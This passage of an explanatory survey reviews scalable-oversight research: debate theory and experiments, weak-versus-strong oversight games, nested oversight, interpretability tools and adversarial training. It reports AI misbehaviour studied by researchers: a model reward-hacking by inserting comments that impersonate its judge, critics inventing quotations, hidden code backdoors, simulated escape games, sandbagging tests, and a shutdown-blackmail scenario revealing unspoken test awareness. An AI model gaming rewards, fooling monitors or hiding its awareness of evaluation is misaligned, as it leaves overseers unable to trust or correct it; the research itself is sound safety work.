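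*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight. It cautions against concluding from the PSPACE theorem that people could supervise models that solve problems this hard. Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, similarly say that debate needs guarantees about exploration, as well as good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Exploration matters because training can't reward an honest argument that a model never tries.

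Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a partial answer for prover-estimator debate. They consider equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it as well as he can. If Alice can almost always provide a stable argument whose parts she can answer, then at every approximate equilibrium of this kind she answers correctly with probability above $1-5\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for error. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, she answers more than 95% of questions correctly. The researchers suggest that developers can tell whether training has succeeded by checking whether Alice's average reward reaches a known threshold.

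That check depends on Bob having trained well, since a dishonest Alice could also earn a high reward against a weak Bob. The 95% is also an average over the questions used in training, so it doesn't rule out rare but disastrous answers.

### Questions that don't break into parts

Some knowledge can't be broken into pieces that a judge can check. An experienced lender may sense that a borrower will default without being able to say why, and a model may have similar intuitions from its training. Some questions also depend on facts the judge can never see. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin.

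Proponents can reply that Alice needs to find only one suitable way to break a question down, even if most ways fail. The lender could cite how often similar borrowers defaulted, which is a different argument from the original hunch but may support the same conclusion. This works when a model can find checkable evidence for a correct intuitive judgment.

It is easy to overestimate how often that will be possible. In an online comment, Irving argues that stability isn't enough without provability, because mathematicians can re-encode a problem so that it always has plenty of independent evidence. This makes the argument stable, but the debater may have no idea how to answer the new subclaims. Irving also says that later oversight experiments have been too small or too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and he hopes for more trials with people and datasets designed to expose the problem.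 Until those trials are run, nobody knows what share of important questions meets both conditions.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of plans to build superhuman AI, discussed their disagreements for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving, who had worked at AISI, was by then chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. They began by taking turns to state beliefs while the other showed how much he disagreed by the height of his hand (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

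Yudkowsky opened by claiming that superalignment, the alignment of superhuman AI, is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement, but he does not think that current institutions are on a comfortable course. When 80,000 Hours asked him when the right time to slow down AI development would be, he answered "Now" and added that a careful analysis would put it in the past.

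The theorems on debate support Irving to the extent that they refute a simple argument for despair, that a weak judge can never verify the work of a much stronger model. They don't settle Yudkowsky's claim, which is about institutions. A company would still have to find reliable judges, train both debaters well and accept that the protocol will reject some correct answers, possibly while its competitors do none of these things.

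## Measured oversight across a capability gap

The theorems on debate assume perfect play, so a developer can't use them to predict how often a weak overseer would catch a strong model in practice. Researchers estimate this by pairing weaker overseers with stronger models on tasks where the researchers know the right answer.

Engels and colleagues measured oversight across a capability gap in 2025 using four games. More than a dozen language models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to ChatGPT-4o, played both the overseer and the opponent trying to defeat it. The researchers could then compare how fast skill in each role grows as models become more capable.

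### Ratings for each role

They gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_O$ and the supervised model's is $E_S$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_S-E_O)/400}}$$

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 76% when it is 200 points ahead, and 91% when it is 400 points ahead.

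For general capability, $g$, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then described skill in a role as a line with a flat stretch at each end:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m\,(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below a general capability of $g_1$, a model is too weak to play at all, and above $g_2$ it has nothing left to learn. In between, each extra point of general capability adds $m$ points of skill. The researchers found all three ranges when they tested the formula on a simple counting game, although some of the weaker models didn't fit it well. For oversight, the important numbers are the overseer's slope, $m_O$, and the supervised model's slope, $m_S$.

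### Slopes in four games

| Game | The overseer's task | As general capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | Both roles improve, the overseer faster |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | The judge improves, the debaters stay level |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden fault | Both roles improve, the supervised model faster |
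| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | The overseer improves, the supervised model stays roughly level |

The debate result is encouraging because stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge. A more capable model argues better for the wrong answer, but it also faces a more capable opponent. The pattern was similar on two other question sets, but on another, neither role improved much. Each set had only 20 questions, so the slopes are rough estimates.

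Backdoor Code has the most worrying slopes. More capable models wrote more hidden faults that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to fool the overseer. The supervised model's slope therefore reflects programming ability more than skill at hiding faults, which makes it less alarming, and it might flatten once nearly every model can write a working fault. However, most of the successful faults were simple conditional statements that a person would easily notice. A real attacker could spread a fault across several files, and skill at hiding it might then matter much more.

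Wargames is the weakest evidence of the four because a third model narrated the story and decided who won, and because describing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

### When oversight keeps pace

Suppose the supervised model is always $\Delta$ points of general capability ahead of its overseer, whose own capability is $g$. On the sloping part of both lines, the overseer's lead in the game is

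$$E_O - E_S = a + (m_O - m_S)\,g - m_S\,\Delta$$

where $a$ is a constant that depends on how much the game favours the overseer. If both models improve and $\Delta$ stays the same, the lead holds or grows as long as $m_O \ge m_S$. Oversight then scales if the overseer's skill rises with general capability at least as fast as the supervised model's skill at defeating it. Mafia, Debate and Wargames meet this criterion over the range tested, and Backdoor Code does not.

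In a hypothetical example, the overseer has a slope of 1, the supervised model has a slope of 0.5, and both start with equal ratings in the game. If each generation adds 100 points of general capability to both, the overseer gains 50 points on the model per generation. After four generations, its chance of winning has risen from 50% to 76%. If the slopes were swapped, it would fall to 24%.

The criterion describes a trend, so the starting point matters too. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for games that favour the overseer from the start as well as games with the right slopes. In Backdoor Code, for example, even the strongest models did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers, but by these slopes the overseers' advantage will shrink.

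The criterion also assumes that the developer upgrades the overseer along with the supervised model, but a human overseer doesn't gain 100 points a generation. If the overseer stays the same, then with the favourable slopes above, $\Delta$ grows by 100 points each generation, and the overseer's chance of winning drops from 50% to 24% after four generations. Without upgrades, that chance stays constant only if $m_S$ is zero. This is the stricter, capability sense of scaling, and only Debate and Wargames come close to it among these games.

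It is also unclear how well Chatbot Arena ratings measure the relevant kind of capability. People may vote for an answer because they like its style, and nobody knows where a human overseer would rank on this scale. The supervised models were playing a role the researchers had assigned in a prompt. A model that had learned to deceive through training might improve much faster as its capability increases.

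### Nested oversight

If the gap is too wide for one overseer, a developer could try to cross it in stages. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the model the developer wants to use. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

Let $\Delta$ now be the whole gap in general capability between the first overseer and the final model, and let $D$ be the final model's rating in the game minus the first overseer's. If both slopes are 1 and the $n$ steps are equal, the chance that every step succeeds is

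$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D-\Delta+\Delta/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

Adding steps makes each one easier, because $\Delta/n$ shrinks, but it also gives the process more chances to fail, which is why the whole expression is raised to the power $-n$.

| General gap $\Delta$ | Gap in the game $D$ | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 50% | 57.7% | 52% |
| 400 | 400 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
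| 800 | 400 | 9.1% | 25% | 33.3% |

In the top row, the overseer would have a 400-point advantage in the game if both models had the same general capability. That advantage cancels the general capability gap, so a single step is an even contest. With two steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead in each contest and wins each 76% of the time, so it wins both 57.7% of the time. With four steps, it wins each contest 85% of the time, but it is less likely to win all four than to win both with two steps.

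The middle row describes a game that favours neither side. Splitting the gap in two leaves each overseer 200 points behind, with a 24% chance of winning, and both steps must succeed. Engels and colleagues found that a single step is best whenever the overseer has no advantage at equal capability, so nesting can help only when the overseer already has one.

The bottom row has the same 400-point advantage as the top row but twice the general gap. Nesting raises the chance of success from 9.1% to 33.3%, which is still well below the best result in the top row. A wider gap makes success less likely even in a game that suits the overseer.

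Using the slopes they had measured, the researchers estimated that nested oversight across a general gap of 400 points would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's higher figure is close to chance, because a judge who tossed a coin between the two answers would be right 50% of the time. The models in the study spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so all four estimates assume that the slopes hold beyond the data.

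A deeper problem with treating these percentages as the chance of controlling a powerful AI is that the games measure only detection. Nested oversight also needs every success to produce a model that the developer can trust with the next step. An overseer that finds the hidden fault in a program wins the game, but the model that wrote the fault is no more trustworthy than before. The developer would still have to retrain it and find out whether the training had worked.

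Detection may be enough if the developer has a safe fallback. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned coding agent's violations close to a chosen rate by pushing it towards a cautious default action when their combined concerns were large enough. However, the method requires feedback after each action on whether that action caused harm.

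### Debate and hidden information

Debate has the longest experimental record of these protocols. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In early trials in 2022, short debates about long reading passages did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024. Their debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer. Making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage weakens when the judge can also read the passage. Some of the benefit apparently came from debaters quoting evidence the judge could not otherwise see.

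This matters because an overseer often has all the evidence but can't interpret it. The bank's engineer can read every line of a code change but may not understand what it does. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, tested weaker judges on mathematics, programming and logic problems that they could see in full. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the hidden-passage experiments, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

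### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions that explain why these results differ. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Because the critic can agree, neither model has to defend an answer it evaluates as wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

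The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
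| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The capability gap alone doesn't explain which judges benefited from debate. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair have almost the same gap in solo performance, but only the Qwen judge gained much. Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better at this than the judge.

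The judge also had to check what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts examined when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one, tending instead to summarise the critic's opinion. The study can't show which condition matters more, because it covered only five pairs of models and both failures occurred in the same two pairs. Still, a developer can measure both conditions before relying on debate, so this finding is more useful than an average across all pairs would be.

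When debate did help, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one good critique may be enough for checking finished work.

A weak judge might also find a debate harder to follow than an agreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two models settle their differences step by step instead of trying to win. This method outperformed debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but underperformed it by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. These results come from one pair of models, and consensus offers little protection when both models make the same mistake.

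### Human judges

Most of these experiments used a language model as the judge, although debate was originally meant to help people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and asked them about scientific and technological developments outside their expertise, designing the study so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim.

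People chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Consultancy didn't help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. A weighted vote among several judges was the most accurate, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real improvements for people who started with misconceptions, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time on a two-option question would still give a model a very noisy training signal.

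Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data provide no statistical support for the claim.

Language-model judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Both models started with far less room to improve than the people, so the contrast doesn't prove that people are better at following debates, but it is a good reason not to assume that a protocol tested on AI judges will work the same way for people, or vice versa.

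### Training against a weaker judge

All of these studies used debate to check answers from models that were not learning from the judge's verdicts. Training is a harder test because the supervised model has thousands of chances to learn what the judge gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the same model also learned to write critiques of its own solutions and was rewarded for a critique when the judge rejected the solution.

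Without a critic, the model soon learned to cheat by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Debate's peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the remaining gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without the correct answers can't rely on stopping at the peak.

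The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its chain of thought and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge easier to fool, but adding a round in which the model answered its critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the stronger judge. Extra rounds may therefore be worth including in training, even though Elasky and colleagues found them useless for checking finished answers.

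The critic could also cheat. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solution had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues report that a 2026 experiment by Wells and others also improved accuracy but produced critics that won with spurious objections. They think debate training probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

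The critic's ability to tell whether a solution was correct was also not enough to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

This is the best evidence so far that debate can slow the kind of overoptimization that makes a fixed judge unreliable, but it covers only a small capability gap. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems alone, and the trained model never did much better. The word limit may also matter more as the work gets harder. A critic can point out an arithmetic error in 150 words, but explaining why a change to a bank's payment software will fail might take several pages.

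## Interpretability

The judges and critics in these experiments could assess only what a model wrote. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside the network, called activations, which exist even when a model writes nothing before it acts. Activations are also easy to collect. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while researchers like him can look at billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes. Interpreting the activations is the hard part, and some methods rely on people to do it while others rely on compute or further models, so interpretability as a whole doesn't fit any one of the three senses of scaling.

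### Tracing a circuit by hand

A circuit is a group of connected parts of a network that together carry out a step of its work. Suppose the bank wants to know why its coding model left out a check on the account balance. A researcher could use a method Anthropic published in 2025. The researcher first replaces the parts of the model that are hardest to read with a substitute trained to do the same computation using more readable features (ht0324, *Circuit Tracing*). A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to stand for one concept, such as an account balance. Software then draws an attribution graph, which traces the intermediate steps between one prompt and one response (Willison, 2025).

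The researcher reads texts that activate each feature, names the features and forms a hypothesis about how they work together. The researcher can test the hypothesis by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changes as expected. Anthropic's researchers used this method to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

Researchers needed a few hours to study each prompt, even if it was only tens of words long, and the resulting graph captured only a fraction of the model's computation. At three hours a prompt, the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety could study about 400,000 prompts a year, far fewer than the number of decisions Anthropic's agents make in a month. Software can also draw graphs faster than people can read them. When Anthropic released its tools to the public, it included graphs its researchers had not yet analysed.

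Manual circuit analysis is therefore limited by human labour. A finding about one prompt can hold for many others, as the multilingual result suggests, so the hours of analysis don't have to grow in proportion to the number of outputs. But somebody has to check how far each finding extends, and a model that does more kinds of work has more circuits to study.

### Sparse autoencoders

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this by rewriting the activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized model. If $x$ is the list of activations at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

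$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. If every direction has length 1, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given token. Nobody has to label anything, because the activations are the target.

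Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes. They called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

In each case, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

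When Templeton and colleagues divided compute optimally between more features and longer training, the loss of their sparse autoencoders fell approximately as a power law. OpenAI fitted similar laws to autoencoders trained on GPT-4, the largest with 16 million features, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Sparse autoencoders therefore scale well with compute, as measured by training loss. Templeton and colleagues call this loss "only a proxy" for what they want, which is interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour.

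### What a lower error leaves out

A simplified calculation shows how the proxy can neglect things that matter. Suppose a concept appears with strength $a$ in a share $p$ of tokens, in a direction that no other feature uses. If the autoencoder represents it with strength $f$, the loss on those tokens is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$. This is lowest at $f = a-\lambda/2$, and having the feature reduces the average loss by

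$$p\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5. Giving a feature to a concept of strength 10 that appears in one token in a thousand then reduces the loss by about 0.056. If the concept appears in one token in a million, the reduction is a thousand times smaller, so training is less likely to produce a feature for it. A concept with a strength below 2.5 gets no feature, however common it is.

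Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. More compute should therefore reveal more concepts, but in order of how much they affect the loss, not how much they matter for safety. A plan to deceive an overseer might be both rare and weakly represented. Finding a feature for deception is also little evidence that a model lies, because a model can represent lying when it reads a novel. The researchers warn against confusing knowledge of lies with actual lying.

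The names people give to features can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the Golden Gate Bridge feature usually activates on text unrelated to the bridge, and the name fits only its strongest activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* adds that different teams mapping the same model reported different results, which is hard to explain if the features are the model's own basic units.

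The true features of real models are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in important ways, but the result is a clear warning that this method can improve with compute without converging on the true features.

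### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models had been one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, but in 2025 the team gave this research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already help with something useful. As a test, they chose detecting harmful intent in requests to one of Google's Gemma models, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards) that the detectors had not seen in training.

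The competing method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples. It was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe fitted to the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse, which suggests the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

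This result alone would not have made Smith and colleagues change direction. Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods matched autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as finding poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

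Autoencoders have the advantage that they can find something nobody was looking for. A probe can find only what somebody has already thought to label, and the training set in this experiment had about 4,000 examples. Smith and colleagues learned from autoencoders that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a detector could have exploited. They kept autoencoders as a tool for this kind of exploration and said that some of the flaws might be fixable. Kantamneni and colleagues also leave open the possibility that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

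Exploration seems to be the strongest remaining case for autoencoders, but it again requires someone to look through the features and notice that brackets are a problem. Linear probes also require human work, but at a different point, because people have to supply examples of each new thing they want to detect.

### Descriptions written by models

At one minute each, a person would need almost a century of full-time work to name the 11.7 million features in use in the largest of the three dictionaries, so researchers have language models do it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure. One model reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a description of the feature. A second model uses only that description to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new passages. The description's score is the correlation between these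 predictions and the real activations.

Nobody has to grade the descriptions, because the network's own activations are the ground truth. Transluce, the research organisation where Huang and colleagues work, has also trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write descriptions that scored higher than those of the much larger GPT-4. So the describing model may not need to be as capable as the model it describes, at least for this narrow task.

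The score favours descriptions that the predicting model can use easily, which may not be the ones that help a person most. Smith and colleagues also object to averaging the score over all features. Suppose a dictionary has 990 clear features that are rarely active and ten obscure ones that are active on every token. Averaged over all features, the dictionary is 99% clear. But if ten of the clear features are active on a typical token, half of the features active there are obscure. Smith and colleagues explored weighting each feature by how often it is active, which corrects this error.

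### Models trained to read activations

Even with a list of described features, someone still has to work out what the model is doing. Huang and colleagues trained a system to answer questions about a model directly from its activations. For each token, an encoder reads the activations of a small Llama model and selects 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder receives only those concepts and predicts the text that comes next. Because any web page already contains the words to be predicted, the system can learn from enormous amounts of unlabeled text. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer questions, such as whether the model assumed a user was married.

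The researchers trained the system on between 18 million and 144 million tokens of text. The decoder's predictions improved steadily with more text, but the concepts' interpretability scores began to level off at around 100 million tokens. Sparse autoencoders with 50 active features overtook the new system once both were trained on more than 36 million tokens. The researchers suspect that predicting text may be too easy a task to keep improving the concepts. As with reconstruction error, the measure that training optimised kept improving after interpretability had nearly stopped improving.

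The decoder begins as a copy of the model it reads, with a small set of extra weights. A more capable model would therefore come with a more capable decoder, which gives the method some chance of scaling with capability. Huang and colleagues tested it on only one model, so their results don't show whether the decoder could still read more capable models.

A person can audit each of the decoder's answers by looking at the few concepts behind it. When the model refused a harmful request, it typically gave the user's safety as the reason, while the decoder gave legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active. For a question about whether the model assumed the user was a man, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These names make sense as clues to gender, but a person has to work out the connection.

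Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in ordinary English instead of as a list of concepts. One module describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description, with training rewarding both for coming close to the original, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time, while in most of them the model almost never stated that awareness itself. OpenAI's coding simulations with Astra could not rule out this kind of unspoken awareness.

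A successful reconstruction shows that the words carry information about the activation, but not that they mean what a reader would think they mean. In principle, the two modules could learn to use "evaluation" as a code for something else. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes other problems with models trained to answer questions about activations. One such model could detect that researchers had nudged another model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, before any change was visible in the text. But when asked why a model had changed course in its reasoning, it sometimes gave answers too vague to identify the reason.

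If a developer trained the supervised model until the reader no longer detected any problems, the reader would become a proxy reward, and the supervised model could learn to produce activations that the reader misdescribes. Using the reader only for audits reduces this risk, but the developer then can't train away the problems it detects.

### Transluce's plan for an oversight model

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes Transluce's plan for a single assistant that could answer almost any well-defined question about a supervised model, such as when the model sandbags (deliberately underperforms). Transluce plans to express each question as a short program that experiments on the model.

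To test for sandbagging, the program takes a description of a kind of task and generates 20 tasks that fit it. It gives each task to the supervised model twice, once with a label saying it is a safety evaluation and once without. A judge rates the skill of every answer from 0 to 10. The program prints whether the average rating was more than 1.5 points lower with the label, followed by the task description.

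The assistant learns by predicting each printed result from the code and the results before it. Because the description comes last, the assistant has to infer which kinds of task could have caused the drop. If $s$ is a kind of task, the ideal prediction follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(s \mid \text{drop}) = \frac{P(\text{drop} \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(\text{drop} \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

Suppose 1% of the descriptions used in training concern hacking, and half of those lead to a drop, compared with 0.1% of the rest. After seeing a drop, the assistant should give hacking a probability of 83%. If only 0.1% of the descriptions concerned hacking, that probability should be 33%. The mix of inputs therefore affects what the assistant learns, and Transluce acknowledges that an unnatural mix could lead to poor inferences.

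A developer only has to run the program to find the correct answer to a training example. Transluce intends to have a language model write the programs from experiments described in research papers. Even if the model misunderstands a paper, the printed result still accurately records what the program did, so Steinhardt says the training data can never be "wrong".

This is an advantage over learning from human opinions, but "wrong" has a narrow meaning here. The sandbagging result depends on a judge's ratings, so if the judge overrates confident answers, the assistant will learn to predict those mistakes. The program may also fail to measure what the question is about. For example, a model that recognises tests without being told could underperform on both versions of each task, and the program would measure no drop.

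People would therefore have to check whether a program correctly expresses the user's question. Transluce plans to have people write their own questions and rate the assistant's translations into code. A user could then run the code to verify an answer. The amount of human checking should grow with the number of new questions, not the number of outputs the supervised model produces, so this approach should scale much better than reading circuits one at a time.

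Compute would be the main resource needed. The target is about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, or a billion records. If a typical program called the supervised model 40 times, as the sandbagging program does, this would take 40 billion responses. The records would describe one model, so a developer might have to repeat much of the work for the next one.

Transluce proposes to test the idea in stages, modelled on the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4. In the first, it would train small models on about 10,000 records for each of a few tasks and check whether prediction error falls smoothly. In the second, it would train on about 100 tasks together to see whether learning one helps with others. The third would use up to 10 million records and models of about 100 billion parameters. By then, the assistant should beat the first stage's specialised models without any training specific to their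 tasks. Two more stages would use reinforcement learning to teach the assistant to find rare behaviour.

The plan describes what Transluce hopes to see at each stage but reports no results. Its case for scaling currently rests on the analogy with language models and on smaller experiments such as the one by Huang and colleagues, where the interpretability of the concepts levelled off.

### ARC's search for explanations

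The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose approach is one of the six that Hoogland lists, wants to automate the search for explanations of a model's behaviour. In 2025, it thought researchers should use a loss function to measure how good an explanation is, with more weight on the things that matter more, rather than try to separate the behaviour that needs explaining from the behaviour that doesn't. An algorithm would build up the explanation piece by piece until it had used a set amount of compute.

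Suppose the bank's coding model always formats its code in a certain way and, for one customer in a million, leaves the account unprotected. Explaining the formatting takes one unit of compute, and explaining the rare fault takes 50. If the loss weights behaviour by how often it occurs, a search limited to 40 units will explain the formatting but not the fault. Weighting by harm would make the fault a priority, and 60 units would be enough to explain both.

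Compute would limit such a search, since a computer could score each candidate explanation automatically. People would still have to choose the weights without knowing what the model might do wrong. ARC's proposal is also much further from use than the other methods here. It describes what a good search should do, whereas sparse autoencoders and activation readers already run on large models.

### Are larger models harder to interpret?

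The history of the field gives some reason to doubt that interpretability methods will scale. According to Astral Codex Ten, techniques that had worked on artificially simple networks failed on real language models in 2024 and 2025. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* cites a suggestion by Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, that much of what happens in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

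Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, once a pessimist himself, now argues the opposite. He looks at each neuron's poles, the positive and negative sides of its activity, and estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of those in Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, have one main function. He attributes much of the earlier confusion to fixable problems, and he says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, a larger model may be no harder to understand one neuron at a time, and may even be easier.

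In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi reports that some people at OpenAI saw this as a historic advance, while several interpretability researchers were much less impressed. thezvi considers the work important but warns against comparing the 90% with an earlier 1.7%, because the two measure different things. A proper test of scaling with capability would apply the same audit, with the same effort, to small and large models from one family.

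Even if every neuron were understandable, reading them all would also take a long time. Llama 3.1 70B has about 2.3 million neurons, which would take one person 19 years of full-time work at a minute each. That person still might not know how the neurons combine to produce a decision. Automated descriptions can deal with the number of neurons more easily than they can explain how neurons work together.

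Developers still rely on specialists to use these tools. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to help monitor training runs, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

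## Adversarial training

Developers can also look for a model's faults from outside. In adversarial training, an attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails, a defender trains the model so that it no longer fails on them, and the process repeats.

Suppose the bank wants its reviewing model to withstand code written to get past it. The attacker can rewrite a faulty change in any way that leaves the fault in place, such as by adding a reassuring comment. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, give the general formula, which goes back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

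$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x)),\,y\big)\right]$$

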